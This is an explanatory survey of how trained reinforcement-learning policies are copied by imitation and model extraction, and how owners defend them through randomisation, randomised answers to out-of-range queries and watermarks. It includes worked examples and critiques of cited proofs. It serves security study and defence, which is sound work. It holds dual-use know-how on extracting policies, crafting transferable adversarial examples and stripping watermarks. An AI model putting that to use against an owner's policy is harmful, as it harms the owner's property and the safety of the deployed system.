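# Copying reinforcement-learning policies by imitation, and defending them by constrained randomisation

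## What it means to copy a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts learns a rule for choosing its actions, called a policy. Trained policies play video games, plan robots' movements and help drive cars, and many do so where other people can watch. Anyone who records what a policy does in each situation can use those records as examples to train a second program.

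Imitation learning means reproducing a policy from its behaviour. It began as a way to teach machines from human demonstrations, and Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, pointed out that the same methods can copy a trained policy without its owner's consent. The *owner* is the party that trained the policy, the *copier* is the party trying to reproduce it, and the *target policy* is the policy being copied. Behzadan and Hsu also sketched a defence, which Piazza and Behzadan (2021) developed further in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*. The target policy acts partly at random, so that the copier learns less from a recording, and the owner limits how much performance is lost as a result. Whether this delays the copier, makes the copy worse or has no effect depends a good deal on what the copier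 can see and what the copier wants the copy for.

### A task with two states

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, an agent in some *state* takes an *action*, receives a *reward* and moves to the next state. The probabilities of the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action.

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent can move or stay in each of two places, A (hard ground) and B (sand). Moving from A reaches B with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in A. Staying in A works with probability 0.9; otherwise the agent slips into B. Moving from B reaches A with probability 0.6. Staying in B always works, and it is the only action that earns a reward, 1 per step, because there is food there.

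The *return* is the total reward from some point onwards. Later rewards usually count for less, by a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots$$

With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in B forever collects 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A *deterministic* policy assigns one action to each state. The best deterministic policy here is "move in A, stay in B". A *stochastic* policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, for instance "in A, move with probability 0.9 and stay with probability 0.1".

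The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action once and following the policy from then on. V is the expected return from A under the best policy. Moving from A leads to B (worth 10) eight times in ten and otherwise back to A (worth V). Either outcome comes one step later, so V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), which gives V ≈ 8.78, the Q-value of moving in A. The same calculation gives 8.01 for staying in A, 10 for staying in B and 8.34 for moving in B. One wrong action therefore lowers the expected return by 0.77 in A and 1.66 in B. The stochastic policy above, which stays in A one time in ten and otherwise takes the best action, has an expected return from A of about 8.68, roughly 1% below the best. Defences by randomisation depend on such losses being small.

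### How imitation works

**Behavioural cloning**, the simplest method, treats the recording as a supervised learning problem in which the state is the input and the target's action is the correct answer. For discrete actions, the usual training loss is the average of −ln π(a|s) over the recorded pairs, where π(a|s) is the probability the clone gives to the target's action. In the two-state task, minimising this loss amounts to counting, so if the target moved on 90 of its 100 visits to A, the clone moves there with probability 0.9. In larger tasks, the clone is a neural network and has to generalise to states that are not in the recording.

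Cloning goes wrong when the clone has to generalise. Suppose the target follows the best policy and starts in B. It stays in B forever, so ten thousand recorded steps contain no information about what to do in A. In realistic tasks, errors build up gradually. A small error takes the clone into a state slightly outside the recording, where it is more likely to err again. Santana describes this as covariate shift with compounding errors.

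DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) fixes this by querying the target during training. The copy acts, the target supplies the action it would have taken in each state the copy reached, and the copier adds these state-action pairs to the data, retrains the copy and repeats. This requires continuing access to the target. According to Santana, DAgger also normally assumes that the target gives one fixed action per state, which a randomising target does not do.

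Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) needs only an initial recording of the target, because the copy then practises in the environment instead of querying the target again. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the target's state-action pairs from the copy's, and the copy is rewarded for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the target's. This trains the copy to match the target's *occupancy measure*, the expected number of times a policy visits each state-action pair. In the two-state task, with later visits discounted, the best policy starting from A makes 1.22 visits to "move in A" and 8.78 to "stay in B". Dividing the visits to a pair by all visits to its state gives the policy's action probabilities, so a copy that matches the target's occupancy measure also matches its policy in every state the target visits.

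Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, set out how the reward follows. If $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the occupancy measures of target and copy, the ideal discriminator outputs $c = \mu_T/(\mu_T + \mu_C)$, and the reward is

$$\ln c - \ln(1-c) = \ln \frac{\mu_T}{\mu_C}.$$

The reward is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for a state-action pair that the target visits twice as often as the copy, and −0.69 if the copy visits it twice as often as the target. Once the two visit every pair equally often, the reward is zero everywhere. The drawback is that GAIL takes a great many steps in the environment, which is slow in simulation and possibly dangerous on a physical robot.

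Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the target's behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward. Burnwal and colleagues note that inferring the reward is an ill-defined problem. In the two-state task, doubling the reward for food leaves the best policy unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Methods in this family need an extra principle to choose among the rewards that fit. A common principle is to choose the most random policy that still fits the demonstrations.

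All of these assume that the copier sees actions, but a camera often shows only where a robot's arm went, not the commands that moved it. *Behavioural cloning from observation* infers the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model. The copier runs its own robot to learn which action usually takes it from one state to the next, then labels the recording with its guesses. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) uses this method as its starting point.

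Guessing the target's actions from its state changes can introduce errors. In the two-state task, a copier who has tried both actions equally often will label every step from A to B as "move" and every step from A to A as "stay". A target that always chooses "move" still fails to leave A one time in five, so the clone moves with probability 0.8 instead of 1. A copier who knows the transition probabilities can correct this error. If p is the target's probability of choosing "move" and the target goes from A to B 80% of the time, then 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.8, which gives p = 1.

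### What counts as a copy

Security researchers study the same problem as *model extraction*, which means reproducing a model's function from its inputs and outputs, without access to its parameters. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) classifies extraction attacks by the attacker's goal. Recovering the exact parameters is impossible for many networks, because different parameters can produce identical outputs. From behaviour alone, an attacker can at most obtain a functionally equivalent model, which agrees with the original on every possible input. *Fidelity extraction* aims to match the original's outputs, including its errors, on the inputs that matter to the attacker. *Accuracy extraction* aims only to do the task as well as the original, without necessarily repeating its mistakes.

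Jagielski and colleagues wrote about classifiers, where accuracy means agreement with the true labels. A policy has no true labels, so its performance is measured by return instead. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) adapted the terms to policies, so that accuracy extraction yields a policy that earns about as much return as the target, and fidelity extraction yields one that acts like the target.

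Suppose the target is the policy that stays in A one time in ten. A copy that always moves from A has an expected return of 8.78, compared with the target's 8.68. It is an excellent accuracy copy but not a fidelity copy, which would also stay in A one time in ten.

How faithful a copy appears depends on how fidelity is measured. Jagielski and colleagues used label agreement, which checks only whether the two models rank the same answer first. The always-moving copy scores perfectly on this measure, because "move" is the most likely action in A for both policies. Chen and colleagues compared the full action probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between distributions, which does reflect the difference between the two policies. If a target randomises on purpose, label agreement would not show whether the copy reproduces the randomness its owner added.

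Chen and colleagues' formal definition of accuracy also has a problem, because it compares the rewards of target and copy on the same fixed sequence of states. In the two-state task, both actions in A give no reward, so a copy that always chooses to stay in A matches the best policy's reward on every fixed sequence. But when the copy runs on its own from A, it takes a long time to reach the food, and its expected return is 4.74, little more than half the best policy's 8.78. Accuracy therefore has to be measured by letting each policy run on its own, as Chen and colleagues did in their experiments.

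### Why owners care, and when they do the copying

The simplest reason to protect a policy is that training it is expensive. *Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) lists expert knowledge, faithful simulation and real-world validation among the things an owner has paid for. Training on robots is more expensive still because, as *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) observes, every real attempt uses time, equipment and energy, and often needs someone to supervise it or reset the scene. A thief who wants to avoid these costs needs only an accuracy copy, and would welcome one that outperformed the original.

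Confidentiality is a separate concern. In *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) raise the issue of policy privacy for human behaviour as well as for deployed robots. People may want to keep the way they act private, regardless of its market value.

A copy can also be used to prepare attacks on the original, which Jagielski and colleagues call reconnaissance. An *adversarial example* is an input with a small, deliberate disturbance that causes a model to make a mistake. Finding one is much easier with access to the model's internals, and a copier has the internals of the copy. Disturbances that work on one model often work on a similar one, and *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes this transfer as a standard route for attackers who cannot compute the target's gradients. Fidelity matters more than return for this purpose, because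 the attacker wants a copy that fails on the same inputs as the target.

None of the techniques is illicit in itself. With the owner's consent, the same procedure is called *policy distillation*, and people use it to convert a policy into a smaller or more convenient form. For example, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) distilled neural policies into decision trees, whose behaviour is far easier to verify.

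*TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) comes close to a copier's situation. It trained a student robot policy on a simulated pick-and-place task from 1,280 recorded teacher episodes, using only the joint positions in those recordings. The student could not query the teacher and received no task reward; a GAIL-style discriminator supplied the feedback. Nothing in this procedure required the teacher's owner to agree. The student's success rate rose from 26.2% to 76.6%, against 93.8% for the teacher. A method that could read the teacher's action probabilities throughout training reached 81.6%, but with 256 test episodes per policy, that five-point lead could well be due to chance. Without that access, however, the student needed five times as many practice episodes.

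### What a copier has to work with

Published papers make very different assumptions about what a copier can access. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) assumes the attacker has recorded episodes but no training environment, while other papers assume access to nearly everything except the policy's parameters.

| Setting | Source of the behaviour | Actions | Rewards | Environment |
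| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behzadan and Hsu | Passive observation | Visible | Visible | Replica |
| Chen and colleagues | Copier runs the target | Visible, without probabilities | Available from the environment | Yes |
| DAgger, in Santana | Queries at states the copy visits | Visible | Not needed | Yes |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Queries | Visible | None | None, and valid range of inputs unknown |
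| *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* | Recorded episodes | Visible | Not assumed | None |
| *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* | Recorded states | Hidden | Not used | Copier's own robot |
| Zhu and Wang | Fixed set of recorded episodes | Not used | Not used | Simulator |

A copier who can query the target chooses which states to ask about, while one who only watches sees just the states the target reaches. In the two-state task, someone watching the best policy start from B would never see A.

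The last two columns are directly relevant to what a defence can achieve. A copier with both rewards and an environment could train a policy from scratch without ever observing the target. The recording only saves that copier effort, so the most a defence can do against an accuracy copy is remove that saving. The owner's gain is therefore limited by the effort ordinary training takes. This limit does not apply to fidelity, because no amount of training in a simulator reveals which mistakes this particular target makes.

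## How policies have been copied

In published attacks, the copier's access ranges from queries alone (Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) to queries plus the rewards and a replica of the environment (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019).

### A short recording of CartPole

Behzadan and Hsu used CartPole, a standard test task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced. The policy gets a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, for at most 500 steps. They trained three target policies, each with a different algorithm. DQN learns Q-values and takes the action with the highest one. A2C and PPO2 are *actor-critic* algorithms, which learn action probabilities and an estimate of how good each state is.

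The copier recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of a target's play. A full episode lasts 500 steps, so the shortest recording could be just two episodes. The copier then trained a copy with *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (DQfD), which other researchers had designed to give a reinforcement-learning agent a head start from expert recordings. DQfD fits a network's Q-values by minimising a loss with four parts:

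$$L = L_{\text{one-step}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{ten-step}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{size}}$$

The factors λ set how much each part counts. The one-step part penalises the gap between an action's Q-value and the reward that followed it plus the discounted Q-value of the next state. The ten-step part does the same over ten steps of recorded rewards, and the size part discourages large network weights. Only the remaining part involves imitation:

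$$L_{\text{imitation}} = \max_a\,[Q(s,a) + l(a_T,a)] - Q(s,a_T)$$

Here $a_T$ is the target's action, and the margin $l$ is 0.8 for any other action and 0 for $a_T$ itself. Suppose the target pushed right, and the copy's Q-values are 5.3 for right and 5.0 for left. Right already has the higher value, but the loss is still (5.0 + 0.8) − 5.3 = 0.5, and it reaches zero only when right's value is at least 0.8 above left's. A recording contains no evidence about actions the target never took, so without the margin those actions could end up with high Q-values by accident.

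After 5,000 updates on the recording, the copy also started playing in the replica and learning from its own experience. Behzadan and Hsu stopped after 100,000 training steps, before the copy could play CartPole optimally. They wanted the copy for attacking the target, so it didn't need to play well.

In Behzadan and Hsu's first attack, an adversary learned when to disturb the target's observations so that the target would take the action the copy rated worst. They assumed that every disturbance succeeds. On average, 6 to 11 disturbances per episode reduced the target's score by 478 to 491 points out of 500. They concluded that attacks become less efficient with fewer observations, but the effect is weak. Against DQN, the average number of disturbances rose from 7.12 to 10.55 when the recording was cut from 5,000 steps to 1,000. Against A2C and PPO2, the number fell, although the target also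 lost slightly fewer points.

This attack is weak evidence about copying. CartPole has only two actions, so the worst action is the one the target would not choose, and a few wrong pushes in a row will topple the pole. An adversary that got its Q-values from ordinary training in the replica might have done equally well, but Behzadan and Hsu did not test this.

In their second, more informative experiment, they generated adversarial examples against the copy with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every input number by a small fixed step in the direction that most increases the model's error. They then counted how many of these examples also changed the target's action, averaging over 100 episodes of 500 steps.

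| Target's training algorithm | 1,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 5,000 observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 3.30 | 78.19 | 175.11 |
| A2C | 21.58 | 151.47 | 156.44 |
| PPO2 | 74.71 | 112.96 | 173.94 |

With 5,000 observations, the copier could change the target's action on about one step in three. All the copies were trained in the same replica, so the improvement from left to right should come from the longer recordings, though with only one copy per cell, some of it could be luck. A low count can mean either that few disturbances fooled the copy or that few of the ones that did also worked on the target.

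Going by the DQN row, an owner who could make 5,000 observations only as informative as 1,000 would cut successful transfers from 175 to 3 per episode, at least until the copier collected more. The constrained randomisation that Behzadan and Hsu sketch in the same paper is meant to raise the number of observations a copier needs.

### Identifying the training algorithm first

Chen and colleagues expected a copy to turn out better if it learned with the same kind of algorithm as the target. Their attack therefore first identifies the algorithm from the target's behaviour, then uses that algorithm to imitate the target.

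The first stage used 250 "shadow models" per task, 50 trained with each of five algorithms: DQN and the actor-critic methods A2C, PPO, ACER and ACKTR. Every model had to exceed a reward threshold. Fifty action sequences from each model gave 12,500 training examples. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item and keeps a memory of it, learned to identify the algorithm from 200 consecutive actions.

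In CartPole, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time on average, against 20% for guessing. It identified PPO in 99% of cases but ACER in only 54%. A network without memory averaged 60%, so the order of the actions carries much of the information.

Chen and colleagues split the sequences at random into training and test sets, so sequences from the same shadow model appear in both. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognise individual models. This is unlikely to be the main explanation for its accuracy, because average accuracy stayed between 71.6% and 80% when they trained new targets with different learning rates, twice the training steps or an extra network layer.

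The larger problem is that the copier must first train 250 policies above the reward threshold, all of which can already do the task. Chen and colleagues say this only has to be done once, since the classifier can be reused against other targets, but it has to be repeated for each environment. They also say that the imitation stage takes about as many resources as training a new model from scratch. Someone who only wants a policy that performs well therefore has no reason to run this attack in CartPole or Pong. It makes sense only for someone who wants a close copy of the target's behaviour, or in a task where imitation succeeds and ordinary training doesn't.

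In the second stage, the copier trains a copy with GAIL, using the algorithm that the classifier predicted. If the copy's return is lower than the target's, the copier starts again. Chen and colleagues repeated the imitation 30 times and measured the copies' return and fidelity in CartPole only. Copies trained with the target's algorithm often matched the target's return, while copies trained with a different one rarely did. In one example, a PPO copy of an ACER target never reached the target's return.

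Chen and colleagues' figure of 100% accuracy is for copies selected from repeated attempts. In the run they plot, the first attempt fell short of the target and the second matched it. The copier has to measure return in the environment to choose among attempts, so the attack requires access to the environment as well as the target's behaviour.

The evidence that a copy must be trained with the same algorithm as the original policy is mixed. Behzadan and Hsu trained all their copies with a method based on DQN, yet at 1,000 observations the copy of PPO2 produced over twenty times as many transferable adversarial examples as the copy of DQN. At 5,000 observations, the two copies produced about the same number. A mismatch therefore doesn't make a copy useless. These results measure transfer rather than return, so they can be consistent with evidence based on return that the algorithms must match.

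Chen and colleagues also tested the transfer of adversarial examples, using the Atari game Pong. The examples worked better when they came from a model trained with the target's algorithm than when they came from shadow models from other algorithm families. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of copying the target from the benefit of knowing its algorithm.

Their fidelity test gives the best evidence that the copy learned from the recording how this particular target behaves. They gave the target and the copy the same states, sampled 100 actions from each policy in each state, and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of action frequencies. For PPO, the divergence was below 0.05 on 97% of states, close to the result of comparing the target with itself. A shadow model trained from scratch with the same algorithm diverged far more, so two policies can evidently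 be equally good at CartPole and still act quite differently.

How strict is a threshold of 0.05? Chen and colleagues' formula adds up how far each distribution lies from the average of the two, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$d_{JS}(p, q) = \sum_a p_a \ln\frac{2p_a}{p_a+q_a} + \sum_a q_a \ln\frac{2q_a}{p_a+q_a}$$

If the target chooses between two actions with equal probability and the copy chooses them with probabilities 0.71 and 0.29, the divergence is 0.047, so the copy passes. A copy that never takes an action the target takes 5% of the time also passes, with a divergence of 0.035. With 100 actions from each policy, sampling noise alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.005. (These figures use natural logarithms; with base 2 the threshold is somewhat stricter.) The test shows that the copy resembled its target much more closely than an independent policy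 would, but not that a copy would reproduce small amounts of deliberate randomness.

### Does imitation amount to extraction?

Chen and colleagues describe model extraction as equivalent to imitation learning and offer a proof. They define an ε-imitation algorithm as one whose copy stays, on average, within distance ε of the target's action distributions on every sequence of states. A (δ, ξ)-extraction attack must keep the difference in reward below δ and the distance between action distributions below ξ. According to the theorem, a copier with an ε-imitation algorithm can carry out a (δ, ξ)-extraction attack under three conditions:

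- target and copy come from the same hypothesis class, meaning the set of policies that the learner can represent;
- the most reward available from the actions on which the two differ is less than δ;
- ξ ≤ ε.

The proof shows only that imitation implies extraction, so it can't establish that the two are equivalent. The converse is nearly immediate for fidelity extraction, since a policy within ξ of the target is by definition a ξ-imitation. The converse fails for accuracy extraction because a policy can earn the target's return while acting quite differently, as the shadow models did.

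The third condition also has its inequality reversed. If ε = 0.1 and ξ = 0.01, then ξ ≤ ε holds, but a copy within 0.1 of the target need not be within 0.01 of it. The proof requires ε ≤ ξ. The mistake did not affect the experiments, because Chen and colleagues set ε and ξ equal.

More seriously, the proof inherits the flaw in Chen and colleagues' definition of accuracy, which keeps the sequence of states fixed. Take a task of 200 steps in which each correct action earns 1, but the first wrong action ends all further reward. A copy that errs on 1% of steps gets 198 of 200 actions right on the fixed sequence, so the theorem's accounting puts the loss at about 2 points. When the copy acts for itself, it earns the reward for step k only if its first k actions were all correct. Its expected return is

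$$\sum_{k=1}^{200} 0.99^k \approx 86.$$

The copied policy earns less than half the original's return, even though the two agree almost perfectly. The theory of sample complexity covers how such errors grow in general.

The theorem doesn't justify the classifier either, so the case for identifying the algorithm rests on the experiments alone. Chen and colleagues treat "same hypothesis class" as "same training algorithm", but a hypothesis class is the set of policies a network can express, however it was trained. They report that four of the five algorithms used the same default architecture in CartPole, two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so those four could represent essentially the same policies.

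The practical claim that existing imitation methods will work as extraction attacks when the copier has suitable data still holds. This is enough to concern a policy's owner, and a theorem wasn't really necessary to support it.

### Copying without the environment

In Zhuang and colleagues' attack, Stealthy Imitation, the copier has no access to the environment or to recordings of normal operation. The copier can send the target any list of numbers as a state, but doesn't know which values are realistic. For example, the first number might be a joint angle that stays between −1 and 1, or a motor speed in the thousands.

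A simple controller shows why this is hard. Suppose a target steers in proportion to a vehicle's distance x from the centre of its lane, with steering limited to the interval from −1 to 1:

$$a = \max(-1, \min(1, -x)).$$

In normal use, x stays between −1 and 1. A copier who doesn't know this asks about values spread evenly between −100 and 100. In 99% of the answers the steering is at one limit or the other, so a copy that always steers hard towards the centre matches almost all of them. Its mean squared error on the copier's queries is about 0.003. Between −1 and 1 its error is 1/3, the same as leaving the wheel straight, but the copier can't tell this from the queries.

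Zhuang and colleagues found a way to use this pattern. They showed that the target is harder to imitate when the queries match the states it normally receives, so difficulty can guide the search for those states. The copier begins with a guess at the distribution of normal states and repeats four steps:

1. Draw states from the current guess and record the target's actions.
2. Train a copy on these pairs by behavioural cloning.
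3. Fit a reward model that scores states by how hard the target is to imitate there.
4. Move the guess towards the states with higher scores.

In the steering example, the copy would quickly learn the constant answers far from the lane. The remaining errors would lie between −1 and 1, so the next round of queries would concentrate there. Despite its name, the reward model only helps the copier choose queries and is unrelated to how well the vehicle drives.

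Stealthy Imitation consistently outperformed earlier methods that need no data across several high-dimensional control tasks. Zhuang and colleagues had adapted those methods from attacks on other kinds of model. This comparison is the right one for a copier who has no data, but it doesn't show how Stealthy Imitation would compare with copying from even a short recording of normal operation, which would reveal the range of inputs directly.

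Zhuang and colleagues propose a countermeasure in which the owner answers out-of-range queries at random. This greatly weakened the attack, and the steering example suggests why. If the owner answers every query outside the normal range with a random number between −1 and 1, even the best possible copy has a mean squared error of 1/3 there. Inside the range, a copy can bring its error close to zero. The hardest states to imitate are then those outside the range, which don't matter, so the search leads away from the range it is meant to find.

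A copier could try to spot the random answers by sending the same query twice. The owner can prevent that by computing each random answer from the query and a secret key, so that repeated queries get the same reply.

This defence does not reduce the owner's return as long as legitimate inputs stay within the range. The owner has to know the range well, because a robot that meets an unusual but genuine state would also get a random action. The defence also does nothing against someone who watches the target at work, since that person sees only normal states. To hinder such a copier, the owner has to randomise actions in the states the policy visits, which can reduce return.

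### Copying from states and video

A copier who sees no actions can try to infer them, as in behavioural cloning from observation. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (2022) applied this idea to Minecraft. Contractors played the game while software recorded their screens, key presses and mouse movements. OpenAI trained an inverse dynamics model on these recordings to infer a player's actions from video. It then used the model to label a far larger collection of online videos and trained a policy on the labelled videos by behavioural cloning.

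The inverse dynamics model has an easier task than the policy because it uses the frames after an action as well as those before it. It only has to infer which action produced a movement that has already happened, whereas the policy must choose what to do next. A small labelled set was therefore enough to train a model that could label a much larger set. A copier could do the same by recording some labelled play of their own, in the same game or on the same kind of robot, and using it to train a model that labels footage of the target. Since this copier works from footage and never queries the target, the owner has no queries to detect or refuse.

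Another way to copy a policy is to match the states it visits instead of its actions. A discriminator can compare single states or pairs of consecutive states, but single states don't show the order of the visits. For example, a robot that patrols a ring of rooms clockwise and one that patrols it anticlockwise both spend equal time in every room, so a discriminator needs pairs of consecutive rooms to tell them apart.

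Zhu and Wang trained a student robot policy on recorded joint positions. Their discriminator took as input the eight joint positions from a single state, with no information about the object the robot was moving. In one episode the student put the object on the plate, as required, then picked it up and removed it. The object was in place at the end of 58.6% of the student's episodes and 77.3% of the teacher's. Ignoring the order of states might be part of the reason, but a comparison method that used the teacher's action probabilities showed a similar tendency to complete the task and then undo it.

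In one of Zhu and Wang's failed attempts, an early discriminator could tell teacher from student with 99.8% accuracy, but the student learned nothing from it. In another, the rewards were random noise, yet the success rate during training still peaked at 42%, so a high point in a training curve is poor evidence of imitation. Much of the eventual improvement came after they increased the size of the student's updates.

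The same training run was also continued in two ways, both using the same recording of the teacher. With one pass over each batch of practice episodes, the student reached 66.4% at the last checkpoint tested. With four passes per batch, it reached 76.6% after a similar amount of practice. This result comes from one task and one run of each kind, but it suggests that the number of observations a copier needs depends partly on its computing power, because more computation can partly make up for a small recording. A defence that makes each observation less informative may therefore delay a copier with more computing power less than one with little.

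### Larger robot policies

Zhu and Wang's student was a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *TILDE* (2026) presents distillation as a way for a student to gain the abilities of a large pretrained robot model without repeating its costly training. The student learns from human demonstrations, from the teacher's answers in states the student reaches, and from recordings of the teacher recovering from difficult situations, which address the compounding errors of plain behavioural cloning.

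*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) describes copying a policy that plays air hockey with a robot. The student networks had access only to the teacher's actions, not to its internal state or the true position of the puck. They first learned from 20,000 complete episodes, or 713,257 steps. The students of each network type then played another 20,000 episodes, and the teacher supplied the action it would have taken at every step, much as in DAgger.

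This teacher has a memory, so its action depends on earlier observations in the episode as well as the current one. To label the students' episodes, it had to process each one from the beginning, updating its memory as it went. A hostile copier of such a policy would also need to send whole sequences of observations, because isolated queries would produce misleading answers.

The initial recording is over 140 times as long as the largest one in Behzadan and Hsu's experiments. The researchers had unrestricted access to the teacher and no reason to minimise the number of observations, so copying a robot policy may need fewer.

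### Watermarks

An owner who can't prevent copying might want to prove it afterwards. A *watermark* is a hidden regularity that the owner builds into a policy's behaviour and can later test for in a suspected copy. A watermark helps against imitation only if the copy inherits it.

Chen and colleagues tested an early kind of watermark, which relies on secret trigger states. The owner picks five states that never occur in normal play, assigns an action to each, and trains the policy to perform those actions in sequence in a verification environment. To check a suspect policy, the owner runs it in that environment and sees whether it follows the sequence.

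One experiment used GAIL to copy nine watermarked CartPole policies, three each trained with DQN, A2C and PPO. The copies performed as well as the originals in ordinary CartPole but failed to reproduce the watermark sequence in the verification environment. This is to be expected, because the copier records ordinary play, in which the trigger states never appear. Nothing trains the copy to respond to those states in any particular way.

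*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies trigger-based marks to large robot models. It assumes that the infringer fine-tunes the released model, whose parameters already contain the mark. Someone who copies a policy by imitating its behaviour does not have those parameters.

Other marks are present all the time. Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, hide one in a policy's randomness, so that an auditor can detect it from video of the robot. Many robot policies choose an average action μ and add random noise scaled by a factor Σ. The watermarked policy takes the action

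$$\tilde a_k = \mu_k + \Sigma_k W_k,$$

where W is noise generated from a secret seed and filtered so that its energy lies in a secret frequency band. At any single step, W has the same normal distribution as ordinary noise. Over time, it wobbles at particular frequencies in a pattern that the owner can regenerate from the seed.

The auditor measures *coherency*, a kind of correlation at each frequency, between that pattern and the robot's observed movements. Motors and inertia distort the signal, but if they act as a fixed linear filter, they leave the coherency unchanged. If S is the ratio of the watermark's power to that of everything else at a given frequency, then

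$$|C|^2 = \frac{S}{S+1}.$$

A watermark of equal power gives a squared coherency of 0.5, and one with a tenth of the power gives 0.09. More random policies are therefore easier to watermark, and a deterministic policy can't carry this watermark.

Amir and colleagues tested the method on a real wheeled robot, using motion capture, and on simulated robots, using rendered camera footage. Detection was close to perfect in most tests with around 1,000 policy decisions. Detectors with the wrong key failed. The watermark had little effect on performance once the researchers chose a suitable frequency band.

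They did not test imitated copies. In an appendix, they acknowledge that policy distillation may well remove the watermark, but argue that copying this way would take a lot of resources and would usually reduce performance. Zhu and Wang's student did perform worse than its teacher, but it needed only a fairly small recording, a pretrained model and simulated practice, so the resources required aren't always prohibitive.

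Judging by the method's mathematics, a copy would probably lose the watermark. A clone trained on state-action pairs learns the probability of each action in each state, then draws its own noise. Even if it learned that the target's noise tends to fluctuate at certain frequencies, it wouldn't have the seed that generates the particular sequence the auditor checks for.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, ran the missing experiment on a related watermark. The robot models they studied produce each short burst of movement from a list of random numbers z. Their watermark mixes these with a secret list r, which a key generates afresh for every marked burst:

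$$z' = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,z + \beta r.$$

The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so z′ has exactly the same distribution as z, and the movements look ordinary to anyone without the key. The owner estimates z′ from the movements and checks whether it correlates with r. With 16 recorded episodes, this test detected every marked model at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Liu and colleagues then trained students on the two watermarked models' outputs by behavioural cloning. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a marked policy scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.504 for students of one model and 0.508 for students of the other, so the watermark was no longer detectable.

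They also tried a version designed for students to learn. It replaced the fresh secret numbers with a small table of fixed adjustments, and the robot's current state determined which one applied. The target therefore moved in a slightly unusual but repeatable way in each kind of situation, and its students learned to do the same, with an AUC between 0.74 and 0.87. However, the random numbers no longer followed their normal distribution, and the small table left far fewer possible keys.

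An AUC in that range is weak grounds for an accusation. If the scores of copies and innocent policies follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that falsely flags 1% of innocent policies would detect only about 8% of copies at an AUC of 0.74, and 23% at 0.87.

The two results follow because behavioural cloning learns a policy's action probabilities. If a watermark leaves the probability of every action in every state unchanged, clones of the marked and unmarked policies learn from the same probabilities, so nothing in a clone can reveal which policy it came from. For copies to inherit a watermark, it must change how the policy acts in states the copier observes. That change may reduce the policy's performance, and a copier who finds it can try to remove it by further training.

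## How many samples a copy needs

A clone's mistakes tend to lead to more mistakes, a problem known as *compounding error*. The same error rate therefore reduces performance more in a long episode than in a short one.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a general formula for the pessimistic case in which the first error ends all further reward. If each step earns up to 1 point and the clone errs with probability ε per step, a first error at step t of an H-step episode costs H − t + 1 points, so the expected loss is

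$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \le \min(H,\ \varepsilon H^2).$$

With ε = 0.001, the clone loses about 19 points in a 200-step episode and 71 in a 400-step one. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss because the clone has twice as many chances to make an error, and each error spoils more steps.

### The classical bounds

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate two standard limits on how far a copy's expected return can fall below the target's. They use five quantities:

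- H, the *horizon*, is the number of steps in an episode.
- R, the *reward range*, is the highest possible return, with 0 as the lowest.
- Π, the *policy class*, is the set of policies the copier's learner can represent, and |Π| is how many there are. (A neural network can represent infinitely many, but a finite class keeps the mathematics simple.)
- n is the number of recorded trajectories, each a complete episode.
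- μ, the *recoverability*, is the most Q-value that a single wrong action can lose. It is small if the target could easily repair the damage.

Both limits assume that the target is deterministic and belongs to Π.

For behavioural cloning, take a policy that disagrees with the target somewhere in a fraction q of the target's episodes. The probability that n recorded episodes reveal no disagreement is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). There are at most |Π| such policies, so the chance that any of them fits the whole recording is at most |Π|e^(−qn). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ gives

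$$q = \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

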